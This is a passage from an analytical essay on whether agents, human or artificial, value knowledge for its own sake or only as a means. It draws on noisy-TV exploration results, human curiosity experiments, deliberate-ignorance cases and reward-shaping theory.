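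| What the program was rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the dot pattern | 6.84 |
| Visiting seldom-visited squares | 5.59 |
| Improvement after a single observation | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the square's position | 2.22 |
| Error above an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true level of noise | 1.74 |

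The program that sought prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half because it spent nearly all its time among the random dots. Both novelty rewards in the table used random network distillation, but their results differed greatly because they measured the familiarity of different things. A square's position stays the same between visits, so the position becomes familiar even if the dots do not.

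Surprisingly, rewarding improvement worked worse on average than moving at random. Learning progress on noise averages zero in theory, but a single observation is a very unreliable measure of it. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain after learning, and rewards only the error above that level. Estimating how predictable something is turns out to be easier than predicting it. The critic's estimate for the random squares was within 5% of the true value after about 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the program spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

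Hou and colleagues also use a second network, which estimates the expected error of the previous version of the program. The reward is this estimate minus the current error. They prove that, under assumptions that include bell-shaped noise, this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. If the reward used a single earlier error instead of the expected one, it could be negative even when the program had learned something.

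In one test, the program drives a small car in a valley and can choose an action that freezes the car and shows the program random readings. Without that action, the learning-progress program visited 76.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed, and four of the six other programs visited more. With it, the learning-progress program visited 67.0%, more than any of the others. One of the others, which looks for errors only in the features that its actions can affect, fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Noise triggered by the program's own action is especially hard for this method because the noise seems to be something the program can affect.

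Another approach trains several models at once and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. As *CIG* (2026) explains, the predictions converge for noise but continue to differ for what the models have not yet learned. Training several models takes more computing. The method in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* subtracts a penalty for variation that learning seems unable to reduce, but waives it when something learnable lies just beyond, so the agent will still cross a noisy room to reach a library. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports an agent that visited every square of a 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region.

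None of this is a general solution. One popular remedy is to measure surprise only in features of the world that the agent has found to be predictable. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) concludes that making such features robust to noise is still an open problem, particularly when the agent sees only part of its world at a time or produces the noise itself.

A program may be attracted to noise because it is rewarded for surprise, or because it is rewarded for learning but has a poor estimate of how much it is learning.

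### People in a partly random world

Many researchers have believed that people are not drawn in by unpredictable noise, such as a noisy TV. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a world of 61 pictures shown on a screen. Participants moved from one picture to another by clicking one of three disks below it. Six pictures formed a path toward three goal pictures, two were traps that led back to the start of the path, and the other 50 formed a random region. One disk on the path's fourth picture led to a random picture in this region. On each picture there, two disks led to another random picture in the region, and the third always led back to the path.

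Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the experimenters had made two of them practically impossible to reach. Each person therefore kept finding the same goal, but its value differed from person to person. It was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. After finding it, people with the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, while those with the 4-franc goal had none.

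Before they found a goal, people learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more of their time in the random region. Afterwards, people whose goal was worth less searched longer before returning to it and spent more of that time in the random region. The 2-franc group searched about as long in the fifth round as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region, though they had already found the most valuable goal.

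The participants were not simply lost. When the experimenters later asked them to draw a map, at least 75% correctly drew each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goals, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

The researchers then compared four computer models of people's choices. The first rewarded novelty, measured by how rarely a picture had been seen, the second rewarded information gain about how the pictures were connected, the third rewarded surprise, and the fourth had no internal reward. The novelty model fitted best in all three groups, followed by the information-gain model. When the researchers fitted the novelty model to other participants' choices, it correctly predicted more than 40% of a person's clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance.

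The 2-franc group's search was reasonable at first, because they knew that better goals existed and the random region was an obvious place to look. But as they learned that the region led only back to itself or to the path, they should have lost interest in it if they wanted either money or knowledge of how the world worked.

The 4-franc group gives the clearer evidence about motive, since money cannot explain its exploration. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of clicks. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, so the analysis may understate that group's exploration. Extra clicks took only time and effort, so the experiment doesn't show how much participants would have paid to keep exploring.

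People may instead have explored the region because they wanted to see all the pictures, which would make the exploration less of a mistake. Only the jumps between pictures were random, and seeing every picture would take about 225 random jumps on average. The information-gain model counted only knowledge of how the pictures were connected, so it would have missed any curiosity about what was in them. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the region to changing channels or scrolling through social media, where new content keeps appearing. They also warn that their models have about 30 adjustable parameters and may summarize people's choices without describing how people think.

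### When people follow their progress

Two other experiments found that people pay attention to how much they are learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 students played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. A character hid behind a long hedge, and the student guessed where it would reappear, then saw where it did. One character's positions were scattered widely around an average that seldom moved. Another's were close together, but their average moved often. The third was in between on both counts. The students received nothing for correct guesses and could change characters whenever they liked.

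The researchers measured learning progress as the fall in prediction error from one guess to the next:

$$LP_t = |X_{t-1} - \hat\mu_{t-1}| - |X_t - \hat\mu_t|$$

$X_t$ is where the character appeared, and $\hat\mu_t$ is where a model of the student's learning predicted it would appear. Students were more likely to stay with a character while they were making a lot of progress on it. When they switched, they preferred characters that offered more expected progress and characters they had seen less, but novelty had the larger effect, especially early in the game. Their guesses about the character with the most scattered positions did not improve over the game, and they liked that character least.

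*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that included an activity no one could learn. In an online game, 382 people guessed which of two foods various monsters liked. In three of the four monster families, a monster's appearance determined its favorite food, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random every time. After some practice with each family, participants made 250 guesses, choosing a family before each one. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The others could choose as they wished.

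The people who expected a test spent 36.9% of their guesses on the random family, more than on any other. The others spent 23.4%, close to the 25% that an even split would give, and preferred the easiest family. So an outside reason to learn increased people's attraction to noise. This makes sense if they didn't realize it was noise, because a family they kept getting wrong would have looked like the one they most needed to study.

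Ten and colleagues modelled each person's choices with a weighted sum of their recent success rate and recent progress with each family. For most people, this fitted better than either measure alone. Among those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out whatever they were getting wrong. From about the 80th guess, people in the second group increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one.

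People who follow their progress can still be fooled, because progress is hard to measure from a few guesses. Two sets of seven or eight random guesses typically differ in success rate by about 20 percentage points. *The Curious U* also notes that the theory of learning progress has no single agreed formula. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes counting a change in error in either direction, which makes sense if a sudden rise in errors means that the world has changed. But then both good and bad luck look like progress, so a learner with little data could find noise more attractive.

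These findings fit with those of Modirshanechi and colleagues better than they first seem to. In the monster and hedge games, people learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could tell if they were improving. In the world of 61 pictures, people were not asked to make predictions and got no such feedback, so a picture's rarity may have been their best sign that there was something to learn. Novelty also mattered in the hedge game, but less as the game went on.

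Seeking novelty can also be a very effective way to search. The earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues used a smaller world with no random region, where a person who clicked at random would have needed about 10,000 clicks to find the goal. The 12 participants needed 118 on average, and a preference for rarely seen pictures explained their search better than a preference for surprise or uncertainty. They had seen the pictures near the goal least, so seeking novelty brought them closer to it before they knew where it was. A mind could therefore come to prefer novelty because it usually leads to useful things, and then be misled where novelty comes from noise. Novelty would be a final goal for such a mind, but the convergence claim is about knowledge.

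### A pattern that is learnable but useless

If a mind keeps watching what it knows to be noise, that is therefore evidence against both ideal motives, but a mind that ignores noise could have either. Even a mind strongly attracted to noise may also value knowledge for its own sake. To tell the two motives apart, an experimenter needs something people can learn but cannot use.

Suppose the prospector can pay to watch one of three screens. The first shows random lights. The lights on the second follow a rule that also reveals where copper lies, and those on the third follow an equally complicated rule that reveals nothing else. She knows all of this but doesn't know the rules.

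| Screen | Wants only money | Wants only knowledge | Wants only surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Learnable and useful | Pays if the copper is worth it | Pays until she has learned the rule | Pays until she can predict the lights |
| Learnable but useless | Doesn't pay | Pays until she has learned the rule | Pays until she can predict the lights |

The third screen separates the first two motives, and the random screen separates the last two. With only the random screen, an experimenter could not tell a woman who loved knowledge from one who loved money.

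The monster game came close to including the third screen, because the favorite foods of imaginary monsters are no use to anyone. Of the people who could choose freely and expected no test, 65% mastered at least two families and about 30% mastered all three. They received a dollar however well they did. But they had to make 250 guesses whichever families they chose, so learning a new rule took little more than some effort, and even a person with no terminal curiosity might have done it to pass the time. The experimenters could have made learning cost money by paying a cent for each guess about a family the participant had already mastered and nothing for guesses about the others. Participants who gave up those cents to work out another rule would have shown how much the rule was worth to them, though habit might explain some of these choices, as it might in the lottery experiments.

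## Refusing knowledge that would harm one's goals

*Deliberate ignorance* is choosing not to learn something that one could easily learn. People ask their friends not to reveal how a film ends, for example, and some patients decline to hear the results of a genetic test. According to Good's theorem, accepting free information never makes an agent worse off on average, since the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. An agent whose curiosity is purely instrumental should choose ignorance whenever one of the theorem's assumptions fails and the knowledge would do its goals more harm than good. When an agent with terminal curiosity does the same, it gives up knowledge it values for its own sake.

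In a footnote to his argument that most agents will seek information, Bostrom names two assumptions that often fail in the real world. One is that knowledge has no final value. The other is that agents are not transparent, meaning that others cannot see what is in their minds. The first assumption fails when an agent values knowing a fact, or not knowing it, for its own sake.

### When others can see what you know

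Suppose the law obliges the prospector to show any buyer what she has learned about the hill. A perfect test was worth $20,000 to her when she could keep a bad result to herself and still sell her option for $50,000. Now a buyer who reads that the hill is poor will offer nothing. If she takes the test, she can expect 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000 on average, which is $10,000 less than she would get by selling without it, so she should refuse the test even though it is free. Good's theorem doesn't apply because taking the test changes what one of her choices is worth.

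The value of a forecast can depend heavily on who else has it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines many identical traders who each own 100 units of corn. Next year each will receive 200 more in one state of the world (probability 0.6) or 80 more in the other. They can trade claims to next year's corn in either state, and without a forecast each has an expected utility of 9.54. A trader who alone learns which state is coming can sell the claims she knows are worthless, which raises her expected utility to 10.21. If she also speculates on how prices will move once the news gets out, it rises to 10.88. But if everyone learns at once, prices adjust, nobody gains by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Any one trader would therefore pay to have the forecast alone, but the group should pay nothing for it unless it would also help them choose better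 investments.

These traders lose nothing from the public forecast because they all face the same risk and have no way to share it. People who insure each other can lose a lot. Imagine two farmers who will each harvest either 100 or 0, with equal chances, and suppose that exactly one of them will lose her crop. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what she ends up with. If they agree in advance to pool their harvests, each gets 50 for certain. If someone publishes a forecast of who will lose before they sign, the lucky farmer won't agree to share:

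$$\text{with pooling: } \sqrt{50} \approx 7.1 \qquad\qquad \text{with the forecast: } \tfrac12\sqrt{100} + \tfrac12\sqrt{0} = 5$$

Each farmer would give up as much as half of her 50 to keep the forecast sealed, since $\sqrt{50-25} = 5$.

A farmer would gain from reading the forecast in secret. She would refuse to pool if she was going to harvest 100 and agree if she was going to harvest nothing, for an average utility of about 8.5. But if her neighbor sees her open the envelope, he will reason that she would offer to pool only if she had lost her crop, and he will turn her down. Both then return to an average utility of 5, even though he never saw the forecast. She is therefore better off not looking unless she can hide that she has looked.

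### When learning changes the learner

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent will still have its present goals when it acts on what it has learned. Bostrom argues that most agents have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals, because a future self with different goals would stop working toward the present ones.

Suppose the prospector's perfect test comes with a long report on the geology of the hill. With probability $q$, reading it would give her such a passion for rocks that she would spend all her money on them, a complete waste by her present goals. Reading the report is worth $(1-q) \times 70$ thousand dollars to her, compared with 50 thousand if she sells without reading it. She should leave it unopened if $q$ is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. Gandhi could refuse Land's pill for the same kind of reason, without distrusting thinking in general.

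People often accept such changes willingly. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't yet care much about children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He also suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. If an agent is unsure of its own goals, it may regard a change in them as a discovery. Its willingness to learn something that might change its goals is therefore weak evidence of terminal curiosity.

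A later self may also share the agent's goals but pursue them badly. For example, a student has a 75% chance of passing an exam if she studies tomorrow, and no chance otherwise. Passing is worth 10 to her. Today she puts the burden of a day's study at 4, but she knows that tomorrow it will feel like 7. She will study anyway, because a 75% chance of gaining 10 is worth 7.5, which is more than 7. Today she values that plan at 7.5 − 4 = 3.5.

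The exam is equally likely to be easy, in which case she would certainly pass, or hard, in which case she would pass half the time. A friend offers to tell her which it is. If she learns that it is hard, she will give up tomorrow, although today she thinks studying would be worthwhile even then. The plan is then worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, so she should ask her friend not to tell her. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) lists temptation and the need to stay motivated among the reasons that useful information can have a negative value for people who don't stick to their plans.

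The danger can also come from rivals within the same organization. Bostrom notes that a world government unsure of its stability might choose not to develop technology that would make rebellion easier, even if the technology had good uses.

### Other ways of making decisions

The theorem is about agents that maximize expected utility. Many people want more protection against bad outcomes than this allows, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which they can be rational. An agent of this kind starts from the worst outcome an act could have and adds each possible improvement on it. But where an ordinary agent would multiply an improvement by the probability $p$ of getting at least that much, this one multiplies it by $r(p)$. For three outcomes with utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le u_3$, the act is worth

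$$u_1 + r\big(P(u_2 \text{ or better})\big)\,(u_2-u_1) + r\big(P(u_3)\big)\,(u_3-u_2)$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, improvements count for less and the worst case matters more.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) shows how such an agent can refuse free information. In the example, she holds one of 100 lottery tickets, without knowing which, and must choose between two sets of prizes. The safe set pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The risky set pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 for the rest. If her utility is the number of dollars, the risky set has an expected utility of 1,090, so an ordinary agent would choose it. With $r(p) = p^2$, she values it at only 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 ≈ 990, so she prefers the safe set.

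Now someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether her ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the risky set is worth (10/11)² × 2,000 ≈ 1,653 to her, and she will switch to it. If it isn't, both sets pay $1,000. Hearing the news therefore amounts to choosing the risky set, which she currently values at about $10 less than the safe one, so she would rather not hear it. Buchak's explanation is that evidence can mislead, as it would here if she switched and turned out to hold ticket 1. An ordinary agent accepts that risk for the likely benefit, but this one may not. The news would not harm her if she could commit to the safe set whatever she heard.

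Campbell-Moore and Salow also argue that, if this attitude to risk is rational, even an agent that cares only about having accurate beliefs can have reason to avoid free evidence. A test that is usually right can still mislead, and an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to take it. They leave open whether the attitude is rational. Either way, an agent with this attitude could turn down evidence because it valued accuracy for its own sake, so a refusal doesn't rule out terminal curiosity.

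An agent might also regard its own decision to seek information as a bad sign. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Suppose 30% of people who take a test for some disease have it, compared with 10% of those who don't, because people with symptoms are more likely to get tested. The disease does 100 units of harm, or 60 with a treatment that is available only after a positive test. Someone who follows evidential decision theory and knows nothing else about her risk expects to lose 0.3 × 60 = 18 units if she takes the test and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if she doesn't, so she refuses it, even though the test can't cause the disease.

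A causal decision theorist would take it, because her chance of having the disease is the same whatever she does, and treatment would help if she has it. The evidential theorist would lose her reason to refuse if she already knew whether she had symptoms, since she would then learn nothing more from her choice. Bostrom mentions a stranger case in which an agent adopts an altruistic goal because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere have done the same.

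### What each motive predicts

In each of these cases, knowing something does an expected net harm $D$ to the agent's goals. An agent with purely instrumental curiosity refuses the knowledge whenever $D > 0$. An agent that also puts a weight $\beta$ on each bit of information accepts it if $\beta \times \text{information gain} > D$. If $\beta$ is too small for that, the agent also refuses, but it would give up less than the first agent to stay ignorant.

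The farmers' forecast is a poor test of this, because they will soon see who has lost her crop anyway. Hirshleifer calls such early news foreknowledge and contrasts it with discovery, which means finding facts that would not otherwise become known, such as the properties of a material. For a better test, suppose the envelope also contains an explanation of why crops fail in that valley. The explanation won't help anyone farm better, and nobody will ever learn it if the envelope stays shut. The table shows how a farmer's choice depends on how much she values the explanation, in the same units as before. Leaving the envelope shut is worth 7.1.

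| Value of the explanation to her | Value of opening the envelope | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Pays up to 25 to keep it shut |
| 1 | 6 | Pays up to 14 to keep it shut |
| 3 | 8 | Opens it, unless someone pays her at least 14 not to |

The first two farmers both refuse to look, and we can tell that one of them is curious only from the amounts they would pay. An experimenter could offer two AI agents the same choice by giving each a sealed file and letting each see whether the other has opened its file.

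### People who look anyway

People often look when they have good reason to expect something unpleasant. Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan reported four experiments on this in *The Pandora Effect* (2016). In the first, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens, supposedly left over from another study, which they could click to pass the time. Some of the pens could give an electric shock, of 60 volts according to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* Some students saw red stickers on the five pens that would shock them and green stickers on the five that wouldn't. The others saw yellow stickers on all ten and knew only that some of the pens had batteries.

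According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, the students with yellow pens clicked about five of them on average. Those who knew what each pen would do clicked about one green pen and two red ones. In a second experiment, with ten pens of each color, people again clicked more of the pens whose effect was uncertain.

The uncertainty clearly made people click more, but it may not have led them to accept many more shocks. If half the yellow pens had batteries, five clicks would bring two and a half shocks, compared with two for the students who knew. The clicks on red pens are also hard to explain as a wish to find out which pens worked. The students who clicked them may have wondered what the shock felt like or been bored.

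*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* also offers some support for the idea that people shock themselves to find out what it is like. Participants could give themselves four types of shock during a period set aside for thinking. Most tried all four, and many later said they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, in which they could try each strength before the thinking period began. If they had wanted the stimulation itself, trying the shocks beforehand should have made less difference. But some participants said they had mistrusted the setup, and others may have been testing how much they could stand.

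In Hsee and Ruan's third experiment, which did not involve pain, 53 students were each given a screen with 48 buttons. Some buttons played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, some played running water, and those with a question mark were equally likely to play either. Students with 44 question marks pressed about 39 buttons on average, while those with four pressed about 28. The students who pressed more buttons felt worse afterwards.

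In the fourth experiment, people online could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. They clicked on more pictures when they didn't know what they would see. But when the researchers first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked less and ended up happier. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, regardless of the consequences. But people acted on this desire less once they considered the consequences, which complicates that conclusion and doesn't fit well with Land's view that thinking a question through leads one to favor knowing more.

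*Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) measured more directly how curiosity competes with the risk of harm. Participants watched a magic trick and rated their curiosity about how it worked. A wheel then showed them their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six. If they accepted the gamble and won, they received a token that might let them see the secret of the trick after the experiment. If they lost, they received a token that might lengthen an electric shock at the end. In other rounds the prize was food, and the researchers had asked participants not to eat for two hours before the experiment.

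In the first experiment, 32 people accepted fewer gambles as the risk of a shock rose, and more when they were curious about the trick. A one-unit rise in curiosity, on the scale used in the analysis, roughly tripled the odds of accepting. Ratings of how much people wanted the food had about the same effect. In a second experiment, 29 people estimated their chances of winning before deciding. Curiosity again made them more willing to gamble, but there was no sign that it made them more optimistic, which suggests that they knowingly accepted the risk.

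Lau and colleagues then scanned the brains of 61 people as they made these choices, with about half of them seeing trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Accepting a gamble was associated with activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, whether the prize was food or an answer. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* reports similar activity when people chose to see images of death and violence, but warns against concluding that they found it rewarding, because these regions take part in many processes.

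The risk in Lau's experiments was small but real to most participants. The researchers had set the shock for each person at a level that was uncomfortable but not painful. In the experiments after the first, 89% of participants rated their expectation of receiving it at 3 or more out of 5, though nobody did. The shock had nothing to do with the secret of the trick, and learning the secret did participants no harm. They risked discomfort to learn it, much as the buyers of early lottery news spent money.

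*The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews a set of studies in which people sought unwelcome knowledge. Participants inflated a virtual balloon for money and had to stop before it burst. Afterwards they could find out how much more they might have won. This information didn't help them in later rounds and usually made them feel worse, but they spent effort, time and even money to get it.

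FitzGibbon and colleagues think such choices come partly from an urge that is separate from any expectation of enjoying the answer, much as a person addicted to a drug may crave it without liking it. In one study they cite, people were more willing to hear unflattering things about themselves if they could hear them immediately. The urge can also fade quickly. In one of Golman and colleagues' experiments, 108 people who had failed to solve a picture puzzle could click repeatedly to see the solution, without knowing that it would take five clicks. When the offer came immediately, 64% clicked all five times, compared with 38% when it came a day later.

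Soares distinguishes a drive to find out from caring about knowledge as an end. A person who can't resist clicking a yellow pen, but clicks less after thinking about how it will feel, clearly shows the drive. The experiments give much less reason to think that such people would choose the knowledge on reflection.

### People who would rather not know

People also turn down information that could help them. Golman and colleagues note that patients often decline free medical tests that could guide their treatment, even if they would only have to tick a box when giving a blood sample. Investors tend to check their portfolios when markets are up and avoid looking when markets are down, a pattern known as the *ostrich effect*. People are also more likely to look at their bank balance just after payday.

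Golman and colleagues explain such behavior with three motives. People want information because it helps them decide and because they are curious. Learning something also makes them think about it more, so they seek facts they enjoy thinking about and avoid facts they don't. This third motive can outweigh the other two.

To examine this, the researchers tested how well 498 people could recognize emotions in photographs of faces. Some people got mostly easy photographs and others mostly hard ones. Each person then saw two possible scores, usually 20 points apart, and learned that one of them was their own. To find out which, they had to do a dull task for three minutes without pay. The score had no effect on their earnings.

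| What the two possible scores were | Started the task | Finished it and saw their score |
|---|---|---|
| Both above average | 66% | 60% |
| Mixed | 57% | 54% |
| Both below average | 46% | 39% |

If people thought the two scores equally likely, the answer contained one bit of information in every row, so an agent that valued only information gain would have been equally willing to work for the answer in each. People's willingness differed greatly between good and bad news, but this was a weak test of deliberate ignorance, because someone could skip the task just to save three minutes. Even among people who could expect only bad news, 39% worked for the answer without pay.

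The reasons for these refusals differ from the farmers' reasons for leaving their envelope shut, though the decisions may look alike. The forecast was as likely to be good news as bad for each farmer, and a farmer would have read it if she could have done so in secret. Someone who fears bad news should avoid the information even when nobody is watching, and should no longer want to avoid it when the news is likely to be good. The face test results fit fear better, since participants learned their scores privately and had nothing to decide.

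Investors are harder to judge. One who knows that she sells in a panic has a sound reason not to check her investments when prices are falling, just as the student has a sound reason not to ask about the exam. A researcher could distinguish this reason from fear by studying investments that people can't sell for several years. Checking those can't lead to a panicked sale, so anyone who still avoids checking probably just doesn't want to feel bad.

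A person who wants peace of mind may serve that goal by avoiding bad news. The refusal then fits Bostrom's case of an agent that places a final value on its own ignorance. It shows that the person wants peace of mind more than that particular fact, and even someone who loved knowledge might refuse to hear a frightening diagnosis. But Golman and colleagues doubt that avoidance serves peace of mind for long. They argue that people eventually adapt to definite bad news and think about it less, while doubt can keep troubling them. A patient who cared only about peace of mind and thought far enough ahead might therefore get tested.

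## When the same behavior fits both motives

An agent's behavior depends on what it wants, but also on its beliefs, its skill at planning and how far ahead it looks. The tests in the last four sections work only if the experimenter has a fairly good idea of the agent's beliefs and plans. Otherwise, either kind of curiosity can often explain the same behavior.

### Many goals fit one policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) includes a case where the agent always acts optimally, and the observer knows how the world works and can see the agent's whole *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to every situation. Even with these advantages, many reward functions can explain the policy.

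Let $R$ be a list of rewards, one for each state. $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ is the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount, as before. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the reward the agent can expect from each state onward. The inequality therefore means no other action would lead, on average, to a better state. It rules out many reward functions but usually leaves infinitely many. One of them is always $R = 0$, because all policies are equally good when every reward is zero.

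Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice in any world. But the paper also describes an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to square $x$ and stays there. The agent may want only $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from square $y$, which lies on the way. Similarly, a woman who walks through a library on a shortest route to the bank may love books or may not care about them at all.

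### A reward for learning that changes no choice

An agent can even have a built-in reward for learning and still choose exactly as it would without one. Engineers who add bonuses for exploring often want this, so that the bonus doesn't distract the program from its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus with this property. The designer picks any function $\phi$, called a *potential*, that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

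$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. For example, suppose the prospector's world has three states: the hillside, the laboratory and the mine. From the hillside she can go straight to the mine, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the trip, or visit the laboratory first and learn something useless. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. A plain bonus might give her 2 for every step that ends in the laboratory. A shaping bonus with $\phi = 2$ at the laboratory and 0 elsewhere gives her 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when she enters, then subtracts 0.2 for each step she stays and 2 when she leaves.

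| What she does | Total with no bonus | With the plain bonus | With the shaping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the mine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Visits the laboratory, then the mine | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Stays in the laboratory forever | 0 | 20 | 0 |

With the plain bonus she never leaves the laboratory. With shaping, she goes straight to the mine, as she would with no bonus. The shaping rewards cancel because each potential after the first enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

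$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big] = -\phi(s_0)$$

The total depends on where she starts and not on what she does. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from changes of scale, no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment.

Marklund and colleagues use their three-state model to show that rewarding means as well as ends can fail badly, though one might hope it would work like shaping and guide an agent along the route a human would take. A reward for being somewhere useful has the same flaw as the plain bonus, since the agent keeps the reward when it leaves.

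Shaping can still change how a program behaves while it is learning, but so can the program's initial estimates of value. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a program with shaping rewards learns in exactly the same way as one that has no shaping rewards but whose initial estimates include the potential. For many ways of choosing actions, an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their behavior. A program that seems to like laboratories may have started with an optimistic estimate of what they lead to.

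A bonus for curiosity has to depend on what the agent knows, not just on where it is. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell's *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) therefore treats the agent's history $h$, everything it has observed so far, as part of its state. The bonus becomes $\gamma\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$, where $\phi$ can measure knowledge. They prove that a bonus of this form never changes which way of exploring and learning is best on average across the worlds the agent might be in. Any other bonus makes the agent explore badly in some settings.

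After a negative first result, the prospector's second test brings 0.14 bits on average and no money. If $\phi$ is the number of bits she has learned, the test gives her a reward of 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 at once and then lowers her reward by 0.014 on every later step. With discounting, those later losses also add up to 0.126, so she is rewarded when she gets the answer but would pay nothing for it.

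Ordinary information gain, the knowledge-seeking agent's reward, has this form only when $\gamma = 1$. Later terms then no longer shrink, and the sum is the total amount learned by the end. That total depends on the plan, so an agent with this reward will give up other rewards to run useless tests.

With discounting, a little of this effect remains if the agent has only $k$ steps left, because it lacks time to give back all of the bonus. Lidayan and colleagues show that over those steps it gives up at most $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$ of its real reward, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the potential can have. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $2\gamma^k$ is about 0.01 with 50 steps left and 1.2 with five. An observer is most likely to detect such a bonus near the end, when purely instrumental curiosity should be fading.

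In one of their experiments, a program faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. With a shaping bonus based on how many different levers it had tried, the program tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and it still settled on the rewarded one. A bonus for varied choices, without the shaping form, kept it switching between the rewarded lever and the others. Someone who saw only the early pulls might have called the program curious in both cases.

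It is hard to say whether a program with the first bonus is terminally curious. It is rewarded for learning regardless of what the learning leads to, but given enough time, it will give up nothing in order to learn. An experimenter would have to look at how the program works inside to find out about the bonus.

### Facts that might be useful someday

Suppose the prospector pays $100 for that second test. By the earlier calculation it is worthless to her, but a defender of the instrumental reading can reply that she might meet the same soil on another hill in ten years' time. If the fact has a probability $q$ of proving useful and would then be worth $B$, buying it at price $c$ makes sense whenever

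$$qB > c$$

If the chance is one in a thousand, the fact would need to be worth more than $100,000. The observer sees neither $q$ nor $B$, so the defender can always choose numbers that are large enough.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind that makes small investigations with no obvious purpose, which is a sensible idea. Such a mind would choose what to investigate based on what has proved useful before. It might investigate every mysterious squawk, but dig up a patch of discolored ground only if digging takes little effort.

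Such a mind, though, would lose interest in kinds of facts that had never helped. If two facts cost the same, it would prefer the one more likely to be useful. It would put off buying a fact that would cost no more when it was needed, and it would stop buying facts when it had no more decisions to make. The defense is testable if the defender accepts predictions like these and estimates $q$ before seeing what the agent does. A defender who instead raises $q$ after every purchase, and cannot describe one that would count against the instrumental reading, has made the defense untestable.

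The terminal reading can become untestable in the same way. Whenever an agent turns down a fact, someone can say that it values knowledge for its own sake but doesn't care about that particular fact.

A defender may also explain the behavior as habit, as in the lottery experiments. That could well be right, but it explains where the motive came from, not what the agent wants now.

### Making the means useless

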